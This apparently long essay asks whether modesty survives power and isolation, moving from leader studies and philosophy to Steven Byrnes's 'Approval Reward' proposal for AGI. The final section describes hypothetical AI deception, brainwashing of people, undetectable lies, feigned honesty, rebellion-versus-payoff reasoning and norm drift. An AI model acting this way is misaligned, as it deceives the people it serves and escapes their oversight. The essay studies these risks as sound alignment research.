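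In the experiment, students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, then took up to ten points each from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. Power seems to have revealed a difference between the students, much as the end of surveillance should reveal who has internalized a norm and who merely complies with it.

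But this experiment relied on priming, and its result seems to conflict with the Swiss finding that honesty did not protect leaders. The two traits are different, so both results could be right. The Swiss leaders also had to resist real money for many rounds, while the students had to resist a few points once, and it is probably easier to act on good intentions in the shorter test. Until somebody measures moral identity in leaders with real control, the Swiss result deserves more weight. Moral identity also differs considerably from humility. The standard questionnaire describes a person with qualities such as being caring, fair and honest, but modesty is not on the list, and someone could be proud of having every quality that is.

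### Who gets power, and what they hear

Some of the immodesty of people in charge was probably there before they gained power. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Emily Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissistic people were more likely to emerge as leaders, largely because they were more extraverted.

Keltner thinks groups mostly give status to people who advance the common good, and that power then weakens the empathy that helped them rise, according to the Berkeley Science Review's (2017) summary of his book *The Power Paradox*. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) followed students for about 14 years and found that selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power at work than anyone else. Intimidating others helped them, but their poor relationships held them back.

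If groups reward generosity and modesty, ambitious people have a reason to imitate both, as Boehm's politically sensitive leader does. Once such a person no longer depends on the group, he can stop, and people who knew him earlier will say that power changed him.

Flattery could make a powerful person immodest without any change in her character. Suppose half of a politician's speeches are good, and frank advisers praise 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If three of them independently praise a speech, the probability that it is good is 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³), or about 96%. After she becomes prime minister, her advisers praise all the good speeches and 90% of the bad ones. If three of them independently praise a speech now, the probability that it is good is only 1 / (1 + 0.9³), or about 58%. If she doesn't notice the change in her advisers, she will still think it is 96%.

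Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern (2011) found something like this in a survey of American companies. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement thought better of their own judgement, and were less likely to change strategy when the company did badly. The survey can't rule out that conceited executives attract flatterers. Steven Byrnes also connects power with flattery. Smith advised the fortunate to spend time with people who don't depend on them, which becomes harder as more people come to depend on them.

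### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a neurologist, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that power can cause a personality disorder, which they called *hubris syndrome*. Owen told The Psychologist that it is an acquired change in people with no mental illness. He and Davidson listed 14 signs, including a messianic manner, contempt for advice, use of the royal "we", recklessness, and incompetence due to overconfidence. A diagnosis requires at least three signs, including at least one of the five they thought unique to the syndrome. Seven of the others are also signs of narcissistic personality disorder.

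Two of the signs are a leader's belief that he answers to God or history rather than to colleagues or the public, and his certainty that God or history will vindicate him. Benedict's monks also believed they answered to God, but they expected him to find fault with them.

Owen and Davidson considered American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. Of 18 presidents, they saw hubristic traits in seven but the full syndrome only in George W. Bush. They diagnosed it in four prime ministers: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. They also tried to exclude people whose behaviour might have another cause. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they found hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought he also had bipolar disorder.

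These counts are weak evidence that power changes people. Owen and Davidson worked from public records and biographies, and they knew who each leader was and how each career had ended. Owen had been a political opponent of Thatcher and Blair. A leader needs only three of the 14 signs to meet the definition, and several signs, such as concern with image, are part of a politician's job. The definition also includes only people who changed after gaining power, so the number of cases can't show whether power caused the change.

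Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, said that hubris syndrome tends to fade as leaders lose power. If he is right, this counts against the view that immodest people simply seek power, since on that view they should stay immodest after leaving office. But retired leaders also have fewer chances to act recklessly and fewer people flattering them. Owen also said that he and Davidson did not know exactly how the syndrome relates to narcissistic personality disorder.

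According to The Psychologist, Owen and Davidson recommended preventing hubris through term limits, accountability, "the preservation of modesty while in power" and the ability to be laughed at. Recommending modesty as a protection against hubris doesn't help much, but being laughed at resembles the mockery the Ju/'hoansi used to discourage arrogance.

### Rulers who held back

George Washington gave up power twice. He resigned as commander of the American army in 1783, when some of his officers were angry enough about their pay to threaten Congress, and he left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. He was also modest in manner. When he took command of the army, he told Congress that he did not think himself equal to the job.

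Washington still faced a good deal of enforcement. As a general, he depended on Congress for money and supplies. As president, he faced elections, a legislature and newspapers that accused him of behaving like a king. He also cared deeply about his reputation, which he could improve by giving up power. The painter Benjamin West reported that George III said doing so would make Washington the greatest man in the world.

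Washington showed less restraint towards people who could not hold him to account. He enslaved people at Mount Vernon throughout his adult life, although he arranged in his will to free those he owned. Ona Judge, a woman enslaved in his household, escaped in 1796, and he tried to get her back. She offered to return if he would promise her freedom after he and his wife died, but he refused to bargain.

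The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who ruled from 161 to 180, is better evidence about private attitudes because he left notes to himself, apparently not meant for publication. In these *Meditations*, he warns himself not to turn into a Caesar and calls fame worthless. He probably still wanted fame, since he repeats this point so often. He also tells himself to act as a pupil of Antoninus Pius, his predecessor and adoptive father. This looks like what Kelman calls identification persisting years after Antoninus's death.

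Marcus could have executed almost anyone who laughed at him, but he still needed the army's loyalty, and in 175 one of his generals, Avidius Cassius, declared himself emperor. Marcus also believed he had a duty to the gods and his fellow men, and he never gave up the throne. His notes show that a man with enormous power could keep working at humility, but not that he would have done so without Antoninus, the gods or the example of emperors killed by their own guards.

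All these people still had to consider how others would respond. The Swiss leaders went back to class with the students they had underpaid, and Washington and Marcus had rivals, subordinates who might disobey and successors who would judge them. An agent with no peers, rivals or successors would have none of these reasons for restraint. It would also lack some of a ruler's reasons for boasting. Power makes it safer for a person to be immodest, but he usually still has people he wants to impress. A king who displays his greatness, for example, reassures his allies and discourages challengers.

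## Can someone who knows they are superior be modest?

Imagine that Vera, the best chess player in the world, is shipwrecked alone on an uninhabited island. She knows how good she is, and she knows she will never meet anyone again, so nobody can hear her boast or punish her for it. Unlike the monks in the Egyptian desert, she does not believe that God is watching. She has a chess set and a notebook in which she writes only for herself, as Marcus Aurelius apparently did.

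Whether Vera can still be modest depends on what modesty is. Philosophers mostly use the word for a trait that includes a state of mind, and many treat "modesty" and "humility" as synonyms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018), Nicolas Bommarito, who has a theory of his own, surveys the rival accounts. The blog post *Are there Virtues of Ignorance?* (2009) describes two tests for these accounts, both from the philosopher Julia Driver. A good account should explain why "I am modest" is odd to say when "I am compassionate" is not. It should also allow for false modesty, so modesty can't consist only of behaviour. Experimenters who study modesty have to separate what people say from what they believe. Philosophers disagree about which beliefs matter, and some think none do.

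### Underestimating oneself

Driver argued in 1989 that modest people underestimate themselves. Woodcock (1999), reviewing a later exchange, quotes her definition of modesty as a tendency to underrate one's own worth "to some limited extent", despite evidence to the contrary. A modest person can still think well of herself, like a great pianist who believes she is only very good. On this account, "I am modest" sounds odd because anyone who knew she was underrating herself would correct her estimate and stop being modest. Someone who knows her real worth and talks it down is falsely modest.

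On this account, Vera can't be modest about her chess if she knows exactly how good she is. But she could know that she is the best and still underestimate her lead. Suppose her rating is 200 points above her nearest rival's. Under the usual rating formula, she should score about 76% against him. If she thinks the gap is only 100 points, she will expect about 64%, and to that extent she is modest. She needs no audience to make this mistake, and it may be easier to keep making it alone on an island, where she has no wins against rivals to correct it.

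Driver counts a trait as a virtue if it generally has good effects, and people who underrate themselves tend to provoke less envy. Vera's mistake spares nobody's feelings, but a generally beneficial trait could still be a virtue where it happens to do no good.

Many philosophers dislike the idea that a virtue could consist in being wrong. Driver herself opens her discussion of modesty by quoting Sherlock Holmes, who refuses to call modesty a virtue because a logician should see everything exactly as it is. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) develops this complaint. If modest people lack valuable knowledge, their ignorance is no virtue. If they lack only trivial knowledge, they can still be intellectually excellent, so Driver has no counterexample to the Aristotelian view that virtue requires such excellence.

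Ordinary usage is a bigger problem for Driver, since people often call champions modest who know their results perfectly well. She can reply that these champions are only tactful, but that would mean hardly any champion could be modest, however little they made of their success.

### Getting it right

Owen Flanagan replied to Driver in 1990 that a modest person only has to avoid overestimating herself. He thought most people overrate themselves, so the world needs more people who don't, but has no special need for people who underrate themselves. On his account, Vera can be modest with or without an audience, but she has to remember that her information is getting old. A girl who was six when the ship sank may be the stronger player 20 years later, and Vera would be overestimating herself if she assumed nobody had caught up.

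Not overestimating oneself seems too easy a standard for modesty. A chess player could announce her true rating at every dinner party without overestimating her skill. Flanagan could answer that she overestimates how much her rating matters. That is plausible, but it changes the question from how good she is to how important that is.

In *Modesty without Illusion* (2007), Jason Brennan tries to reconcile modesty with accurate self-knowledge in another way. He argues that a modest person judges herself by an ideal and others by what people ordinarily manage, an idea he traces to Adam Smith. The theory suits chess well because perfect play exists in principle and even Vera falls far short of it. But she can also judge herself by the ordinary standard, and by that standard she is still better than everyone else. Brennan therefore needs to explain why she should mostly think about the ideal.

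### How much superiority matters

Aaron Ben-Ze'ev argued in 1993 that modest people recognize that everyone has equal moral worth and that their own talents do not change this. Stephen Hare made a similar point by distinguishing a person's moral worth as a person, which is fixed, from her worth as a moral person, which depends on how good she is. *Modesty as an excellence in moral perspective taking* (2017) also defends an egalitarian account, partly because people are prone to hero worship as well as self-importance.

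Vera can know that she is the best player in the world without thinking that her life matters more than anyone else's. Suppose the ship's cook drowned while helping her on to a raft. Whether she has the attitude Ben-Ze'ev describes depends on whether she thinks his life mattered as much as hers or thinks the right person survived, and nobody else has to know which she thinks.

Some philosophers who hold this view accept that a person who denies human equality can never be modest. That seems unfair to a medieval knight who never mentioned his victories and gave his squire the credit, but thought peasants counted for less than nobles. The view also seems too generous to a convinced egalitarian who spends every evening admiring her own chess games. An egalitarian philosopher could reply that the knight had only modest manners, and that the woman hasn't really taken in what she claims to believe.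 The second reply is less convincing, because people can sincerely believe in human equality and still be vain about their chess.

Bommarito's account deals better with the case of the woman who admires her own games. In 2013 he proposed that modesty is a motivated habit of not attending to one's good qualities. When a modest person does think about them, she tends to think of their causes, such as good teachers, supportive parents or luck. Vera could give her rating at once if someone asked, but she seldom thinks about it. When she replays her best win, she thinks about the position, or about the coach who taught her that kind of endgame. Bommarito later described modesty as an "inner virtue" that may never show in behaviour, so a person can be modest even when alone.

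Vera must have a reason for the habit, however, so being too busy looking for water to think about chess doesn't make her modest. If she used to avoid dwelling on her ability because it made her short-tempered with weaker players, she has lost that reason. She would need another, such as finding chess more interesting than herself.

One could also object that people have to attend to their abilities to use and improve them, and that someone who never does may underestimate them, as Driver's modest person does. Bommarito's distinction between knowing something and dwelling on it resolves most of this objection. Vera can consider her strengths when she has a reason to, then think about something else.

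### Indifference and honest self-criticism

G. F. Schueler argued in 1997 that a modest person does not care whether people think highly of her for her accomplishments. This may seem to describe Vera, who no longer has any use for other people's opinions. But Driver objected that a person might be indifferent out of arrogance, because she thinks everyone else is too stupid to judge her.

The two kinds of indifference can be hard to tell apart. CU Boulder's *Modesty is not a solo sport* (2026) discusses the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman, who turned down a $1 million prize in 2010 and has lived in near-seclusion since. He said that if his proof was correct, he needed no other recognition. Many people took this for modesty, while others called it "arrogant humility".

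In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) describe Professor P, a brilliant philosopher who is indifferent to status but not humble. He loves knowledge so much that he never thinks about his reputation, yet he tries to cover up his mistakes or explain them away. They argue that underestimating himself would not make him humble either, because a man can think little of his talents and still be hostile to criticism.

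Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues conclude that intellectual humility consists in paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and *owning* them. People who own a limitation believe they have it and recognize the trouble it causes. They admit it, care about it and regret it, but don't become hostile when someone points it out. *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity* (2021) extends this account to humility in general, which also covers limitations such as breaking promises or being a terrible cook.

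Vera can meet this definition without misjudging her chess. Even the best player loses sometimes, and she can write in her notebook that she lost a certain game because she panicked. She can't admit it to anyone else, but Whitcomb and colleagues think that admitting a limitation to oneself is sometimes enough. She may notice fewer faults in her chess as the years pass, because nobody is there to refute her ideas, but she should still find plenty in her fishing and cooking.

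But a person might own all her limitations and still brag about her strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues treat the proper attitude to strengths as a separate trait, which they call "proper pride." They leave it out of their definition of humility because otherwise a timid student who underrated herself would have to think better of herself to become humbler.

Whitcomb and colleagues also argue that a fully rational person couldn't own her limitations and be arrogant about her strengths. Suppose her memory is better than 95% of people's. Her limitation is that 5% have better memories, and if she is rational, she can't take proper account of that without also taking proper account of her strength. This example doesn't apply to Vera, because no one plays chess better than she does. She would have to measure her limitations differently, perhaps by how often she misjudges a position. Whitcomb and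 colleagues also concede that real people are not fully rational and can be humble and arrogant at once. Vera might therefore admit every weakness and still gloat over her victories.

Another worry is that this definition leaves out how humble people treat others. In *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, Baehr (2022) replies that some respectful conduct comes from other virtues, but owning one's limitations, properly understood, is itself strongly interpersonal. If he is right, Vera can still be humble but has lost many of the occasions for it.

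### Consideration for other people

Scott Woodcock argued in 2008 that modesty involves balancing one's own welfare against other people's. Alan Wilson described it in 2016 as a type of kindness, shown in how a person presents her good qualities. These accounts explain why Vera should hold back more after beating a nervous beginner than after beating a rival who enjoys an argument, and they don't require her to be mistaken about her ability.

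On the island she has nobody to be considerate to. She could keep the disposition to be considerate, and would show it if a boat came, but no boat will come, so she will never act on it.

Derick Hughes, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, takes a stricter view. He thinks modesty involves an emotional sensitivity to giving offence, and told CU Boulder that it "cannot be purely internal and private". On his account, someone who plays down her talents without expressing this to anyone else isn't quite modest. By that standard, Vera can't be modest after the shipwreck, even if she was before it.

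A woman who thinks everyone is beneath her but kindly hides it is a problem for the social accounts, because she spares people's feelings yet looks like a clear case of false modesty. Private vanity is also a problem, since a diary that nobody will ever read can still seem immodest. Defenders of these accounts could call the diarist conceited and reserve "immodest" for people who inflict their conceit on others. Some philosophers already use "modesty" for the public trait and "humility" for the private one. If we follow them, Hughes and Bommarito may agree about Vera's state of mind and disagree mainly about what to call it.

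### What Vera might write

The entries in this table are invented examples of what would count for or against her on each account.

| Account | Evidence that she is modest | Evidence that she isn't | Does she need an audience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | "I was only slightly better than the others" | "I was 200 points ahead", which is true | No |
| Flanagan | "I was the best, but someone may have passed me" | "Nobody will ever play as well as I do" | No |
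| Ben-Ze'ev | "The cook's life mattered as much as mine" | "At least the right person survived" | No |
| Bommarito | Pages about the position and her old coach | Pages about her own brilliance | No |
| Whitcomb and colleagues | "I lost because I panicked" | "I lost because of the lighting" | No, though some ways of owning a limitation involve other people |
| Woodcock and Wilson | "I should have been kinder to that beginner", though this shows only a disposition | "I enjoyed making him feel stupid" | Yes, to act on the disposition |
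| Hughes | Nothing she writes for herself | Nothing she writes for herself | Yes |

On Driver's account, a person who knows herself accurately cannot be modest, because modesty requires a mistaken self-estimate. The social accounts define modesty by how a person deals with others, so someone living alone has no occasion to exercise it. Ben-Ze'ev, Bommarito, and Whitcomb and colleagues focus on how Vera regards her superiority and her faults, so on their accounts she can know the truth, live alone and still be modest or humble.

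So lasting modesty is possible, but not necessarily likely. Vera might believe in human equality when she lands and, after ten years of admiring her own games, come to think that the cook's life was worth giving up to save hers. We can use the definitions to identify what she would have lost, but we would need psychology to predict whether she would lose it.

### Is humility a virtue at all?

Aristotle's ideal, the great-souled man, deserves great honours and knows it. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought virtues were qualities that are useful or agreeable. He put humility with celibacy, fasting, silence and solitude among the "monkish virtues", which he said only "stupefy the understanding and harden the heart". He thought better of modesty in the young, which he said keeps them open to instruction and pleases other people by flattering their vanity, since a modest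 young man listens respectfully to every word they say.

Vera has no teachers and nobody to flatter, so to count as a virtue by Hume's standard, her modesty would have to be useful or agreeable to Vera herself. Admitting her limitations easily meets that standard, because if she knows she swims badly, she will stay inside the reef. Underestimating her lead over a rival she will never play again does her no obvious good. Believing that the cook was her equal may not benefit her either, but Ben-Ze'ev could reply that it is the correct attitude whether or not anyone gains from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites two philosophers who argue that the monkish virtues, including humility, may pass Hume's test.

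Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, gave a more disturbing reason for doubt. He had met enslaved Christians who believed God required them to wear their chains "with meekness and humility". W. E. B. Du Bois likewise thought that slavery had turned courtesy into humility and moral strength into submission. The humility both men described was useful to the slaveholders and harmed the people who had internalized it.

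Whitcomb and colleagues agree with Douglass that a humble disposition can be excessive, and they call the excess *servility*. They count humility as a virtue only in someone who owns her limitations at the right time, in the right way and for good reasons. They think oppressors need humility far more than the people they oppress do. They also suggest that humility might help oppressed people resist the belief that they are inferior, since a humble person is slow to believe things that her evidence doesn't support.

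## Would an artificial agent with human-like social drives stay modest once it needed no approval?

Other people had helped form Vera's character before she reached her island, whereas an artificial agent would start with whatever drives its programmers gave it. Steven Byrnes, who proposed Approval Reward, studies how to choose those drives for *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose methods of learning and motivation are similar to those of the human brain. He expects such a system to be ruthless unless its programmers prevent this, and he thinks they might borrow from human social feeling to do so. Because the system could become too powerful for anyone to punish, its good conduct would have to last without enforcement.

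An agent can still want approval after it stops needing it. A king doesn't need his courtiers to like his poems, but he may still read the poems to them because he wants their praise. An AGI with Approval Reward would be like the king, so the bigger worry is that it would win people's approval by bad means, rather than ignore their opinions.

### A reward for being liked

Byrnes starts from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, a *reward function* scores them, and the program learns to favor the actions that score well. He thinks the brain has a reward function too, in which pain scores badly and eating when hungry scores well. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes an innate drive that produces reward in many situations. These situations fall into loose clusters, and Byrnes names the rewards after the clusters. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend is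 happy, while Approval Reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend is happy with *you*.

Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes a basic case in which you are talking to Zoe and each of you is paying attention to the other. You feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased, so you come to want her to like you and what you do. He thinks the effect is strongest with people we admire, and that this is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

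Thoughts as well as events can trigger the reward, so imagining Zoe's reaction when she isn't there gives you a fainter version of the same pleasure. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. When someone he respects compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

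In Byrnes's account, the pleasure of imagined approval, which we sometimes call pride, shapes how people see themselves. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, he will think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a weakness. Among bookish friends, he would think the reverse. He sees himself partly as others would, so the desires they would admire feel like his own. He will then follow his friends' norms even when he is alone, and be proud of it. If Ruth's mind works like this, she may sincerely feel that she chose modesty for herself, although she would have chosen differently if her grandmother had held different values.

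Byrnes places his proposed circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but nobody has confirmed that it exists. He calls its cell groups hypothesized and has said that, as far as he knows, the neurons that would mark somebody as a friend or an enemy are still unknown to science. Smith's impartial spectator and the sense of should also explain much of the familiar behaviour he wants to explain. His theory is also hard to refute because it is so flexible. For example, when a teenager rebels against everyone around her, Byrnes supposes that she admires somebody else, perhaps a character in a film.

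### An admirer inside the head

Byrnes thinks ordinary rewards would not produce this sort of pride. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she saw a robot following the rules, he expects the robot would learn to want to be *noticed* following them, and would otherwise be as deceptive as it could get away with. Approval Reward is different because it responds to the agent's thoughts and plans, including those that nobody else can see.

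In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes illustrates the difference with Alex, who admires Hugh, a man who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's admiration with a clever lie about his own honesty. The lie would please Hugh later, when it worked, but as Alex considers the plan now, he imagines Hugh appalled by it. Byrnes grants that Alex may lie anyway if other motives outweigh this imagined disapproval.

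The example develops an older idea of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who hoped to build AIs that do only what their supervisors would approve of. IDA, in the title, is the training method he proposed for this, which Byrnes doesn't think would work well. Another researcher, Abram Demski, had pointed out why the timing of approval matters. An AI that tries to get a good verdict from a person has a reason to deceive or brainwash them. If each plan is instead scored by the person's present judgement before the AI acts, a plan to brainwash them gets a low score because they haven't been brainwashed yet.

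The same reasoning could apply to modesty. Alex might consider paying a publicist to spread stories about how humble he is. If Hugh disliked self-promotion, Alex would immediately imagine him objecting, even though Hugh might never find out.

Demski also saw two difficulties. No real supervisor could inspect every plan, so the AI would have to consult a learned imitation of the supervisor, which might differ from the original. The imitation might also fail to understand the plan. Byrnes imagines an AI that is trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology and has an idea phrased in terms of undiscovered physics. An imagined Hugh could have no useful reaction to that idea.

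### When nobody will find out

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward would clearly motivate someone to keep a norm even when she is sure nobody will ever know, at least in the short term, though the effect may be slight. In his example, Alice wants to do something her friend Bob would dislike, and she is certain he won't find out. The idea still feels bad because the situation somewhat resembles times when she was caught. Byrnes compares her to a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, who doesn't immediately calm down even though she knows the spider can't get out.

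This differs from the evolutionary explanation that people are generous because they can rarely rule out being caught, since Alice believes she faces no such risk. But "immediately" matters, because someone who sat on the box every day for a year would presumably get used to it, and Alice might get used to breaking norms in secret.

Alice may also not feel Bob's disapproval even when it is real. According to Byrnes, it won't hurt her if she isn't paying attention to him, or pays attention in a way that doesn't engage her social feelings. It also won't hurt if she regards him as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believes he is pleased. Because disapproval is unpleasant, she has a motive to bring these conditions about, for example by dropping Bob and finding friends who like what she does. Powerful people can do this more easily. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward leads them to choose companions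 who please them, and leads the companions to flatter them even if they don't intend to. He considers himself unusually frank, but has felt a strong pull to please the few famous people he has met.

Programmers could block some of these escapes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests making an AGI regard everyone as a friend, and choosing whose approval it cares about by training it to recognize particular people on video. He observes that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. The AGI could still avoid thinking about how those people felt, or persuade itself that they were delighted.

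### The pessimist and the optimist

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time over whether good conduct based on Approval Reward would collapse under an extreme imbalance of power. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the dispute as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist, both parts of his own mind.

The pessimist sees a good deal of truth in the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige, and argues that a superintelligence with this motive would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could detect, so nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward makes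 people cooperate only while they are about equally powerful and can shame one another.

The optimist answers that people also want approval that they could never obtain by manipulation. Some people try to live as Jesus or a cartoon character would wish. They have no way to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, and no reason to try. (The pessimist points out that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them.)

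The pessimist then concedes that pride may work in the short term, but says that real experiences of approval and of getting caught must renew it. People's judgment and behavior deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and who the optimist thinks stayed fairly sane and humble. He is a weak counterexample because he faced elections and a cabinet, so his power wasn't unchecked. Many people would also dispute that he was humble, since he sued political opponents for defamation.

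The optimist's better argument starts from Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, though he knows they will think less of him for it. If he feared disapproval in general, public disagreement should bother him more than getting caught in such a lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing by that standard in private as well as in public. Mere fear of getting caught would be no safeguard in a ruthless AGI, which would wait until it had a very good plan.

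Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme imbalances of power, but "only in a certain kind of setup". This modest conclusion rests mainly on his own introspection, and Glaucon would object that Byrnes has never had the power to act with impunity. The Swiss student leaders who gained more power over their followers' pay took more for themselves, even when they had endorsed a norm against it, which gives the pessimistic view some support. But nobody had selected those students for pride in their fairness.

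A reader of the *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposed relying on caution after all, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley on risk-averse AIs. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing everything, so people could pay it to cooperate. Byrnes replied with an example in which people ask the AI how to prevent a catastrophe. It can rebel, which succeeds half the time; give honest advice, which fails if people reject it; or give pleasing but useless advice and collect a payment before the catastrophe comes. If honest advice is less than 50% likely to succeed, rebelling is better for the AI. The caution that makes it value a certain payment could also make it choose the pleasing advice. The reader disputed these odds. Whoever is right, such an AI would hold back only while rebelling looked like the worse bet, because it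 would have no objection to ruling over people as such.

### Two routes to pride in a virtue

Byrnes's setup depends on how an agent comes to be proud of one thing and not another. He describes two routes, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the *person-first* route, Bob takes up wine to please friends or favourite celebrities who admire wine connoisseurs. On the *desire-first* route, Bob loves the taste of wine. He is excited to see other people enthusing about it, starts to admire them, and then enjoys imagining how they would see him.

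Byrnes suspects that the desire-first route also involves a second mechanism, in which Bob's own pleasure in wine affects how he imagines other people see him. Byrnes used to attribute this to the mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. He now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, though he is unsure of the details. The difference matters for an AGI because a very intelligent system would soon correct a mistaken belief, and might then lose any pride built on it.

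Byrnes distrusts the person-first route. If programmers make an AGI want Hugh's approval in the hope that it will become honest, Hugh will sometimes approve of honest acts and sometimes of acts that only look honest. These occasions have only Hugh's expressed approval in common, so the AGI is likely to learn to come across well to Hugh. Byrnes thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because what Hugh does next depends on how the AGI seems to him. The programmers could try to stop the training after the AGI had learned to be honest and before it learned to fake it, but he doubts it would learn them in that order.

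On the desire-first route, programmers would give the AGI a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. Such an agent might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes thinks this is how he acquired his own scruples about honesty, and he admits that he may favour the plan because the temperament is familiar to him. He also says he would never have thought of such a roundabout method without the human example, and his pessimistic side is terrified that it would have to stay stable in an agent that had unprecedented power and could modify itself.

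### Should the reactions keep changing?

The pessimist has another reason to think that pride needs renewing. Whichever route an AGI takes, it will have learned to find some acts appealing and others repellent, and its programmers must decide whether experience should keep changing these reactions. Byrnes calls this the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*. If the reactions keep changing, they will follow whatever signal trains them, and that signal will drift from what the programmers intended as new technology transforms the world. If the reactions stop changing, the AGI will keep learning new facts and ideas until its old reactions no longer mean what they once did.

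Byrnes doesn't apply the dilemma to modesty, but an invented example shows how it might apply. Suppose an AGI's learned discomfort at praising itself has a strength of 4, and its pleasure at being admired has a strength of 2, so it doesn't boast. Users keep asking it to describe its achievements, and each answer they applaud reduces the discomfort by 10%. After seven such answers, the discomfort has fallen to about 1.9, so the AGI begins to boast without being asked. If its programmers had instead fixed the discomfort at 4, the AGI would never boast in any way it had learned to recognize as boasting. But it might start making people's decisions for them without consulting them, and feel no discomfort because nothing like that had come up in training.

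Byrnes finds both options unattractive and leans towards letting the reactions change, partly because people already live this way. He also hopes an AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about. That hope is reasonable if the AGI values modesty when it first becomes powerful, but less comforting if the change is pleasant and gradual, as it would be for an AGI surrounded by admirers.

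An AGI might also follow every norm while slowly changing them. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AGI that wants everybody to be blissful and also wants to respect social norms, so it gradually shifts the norms towards forcing bliss on people. The optimist replies that the part of the AGI that cares about norms could notice this pattern and object. Byrnes concludes that the problem is real but not hopeless, and that solving it depends on getting the balance of motives right. A humility norm could shift in the same way if an AGI mentioned its abilities so often, and so usefully, that after some years nobody considered it boasting.

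### Objections from readers

Several readers doubted that an imagined admirer would be reliable. One, commenting on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, suggested that Approval Reward works in people because they can't edit their own minds and find it hard to fool others for long. An AGI might be able to edit its own mind and keep fooling people. Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns" of this sort, but no proof that the approach would fail.

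Another reader claimed to have done something similar without any editing, by deliberately replacing the imagined approver with a fictional character of their own design. The reader reported soon feeling proud of doing things for selfish benefit, which had almost never happened before, and being hardly affected any more by the deaths of people they loved. This anonymous report is weak evidence, but it clearly describes the failure, in which the person chose an imagined audience that would approve of everything.

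In the discussion of *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a reader observed that nothing corrects imagined approval. If the Hugh whom Alex imagines comes to approve of the wrong things, the real Hugh can't correct him, especially if Hugh is dead or fictional. The reader also thought that some people might do good only because their intelligence is limited, and that an AI couldn't be kept under such a limit because someone else would copy the design and remove it. Another reader asked what would happen if an AI learned to want the approval of a collective of AIs like itself.

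Byrnes answered that some people keep to a virtue when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. A few cases are enough for his purpose, because they show that a brain can work this way, and he can then try to discover how. But these people all have ordinary human brains and power, so a reader may still suspect that these limits are what keep them good.

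### From honesty to modesty

Byrnes is mainly concerned with honesty and helpfulness, so applying the argument to modesty is an inference. Approval Reward also makes people seek prestige and credit, and it leads to modesty only where the people they admire dislike boasting. An AGI that cared about the approval of a Ju/'hoan camp might learn to call its work worthless, while one that cared about a sales team's approval would learn to announce its successes. A stronger drive would not produce more modesty either. Byrnes has speculated that narcissistic personality disorder comes from an unusually strong reaction to other people's attention, which intensifies all the effects of Approval Reward.

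Modesty may also be harder to teach than honesty on the person-first route. Hugh may eventually discover that a statement was false. But if an AGI always speaks modestly while privately considering itself far above him, he may never find out. His reactions could train the AGI to speak modestly but would do little to change its opinion of him. That opinion would show only when the AGI had the power to treat him as an inferior.

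The desire-first route looks more promising, though it would produce something rather different. An AGI that took pride in being correct would have a reason to look for its own errors and admit them, which comes close to owning one's limitations. But it would have no particular reason to be quiet about its strengths, and if it were better than every human at everything, it would presumably say so when the subject came up. Byrnes calls his favourite design a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would keep arguing when it thought somebody was making an important mistake.

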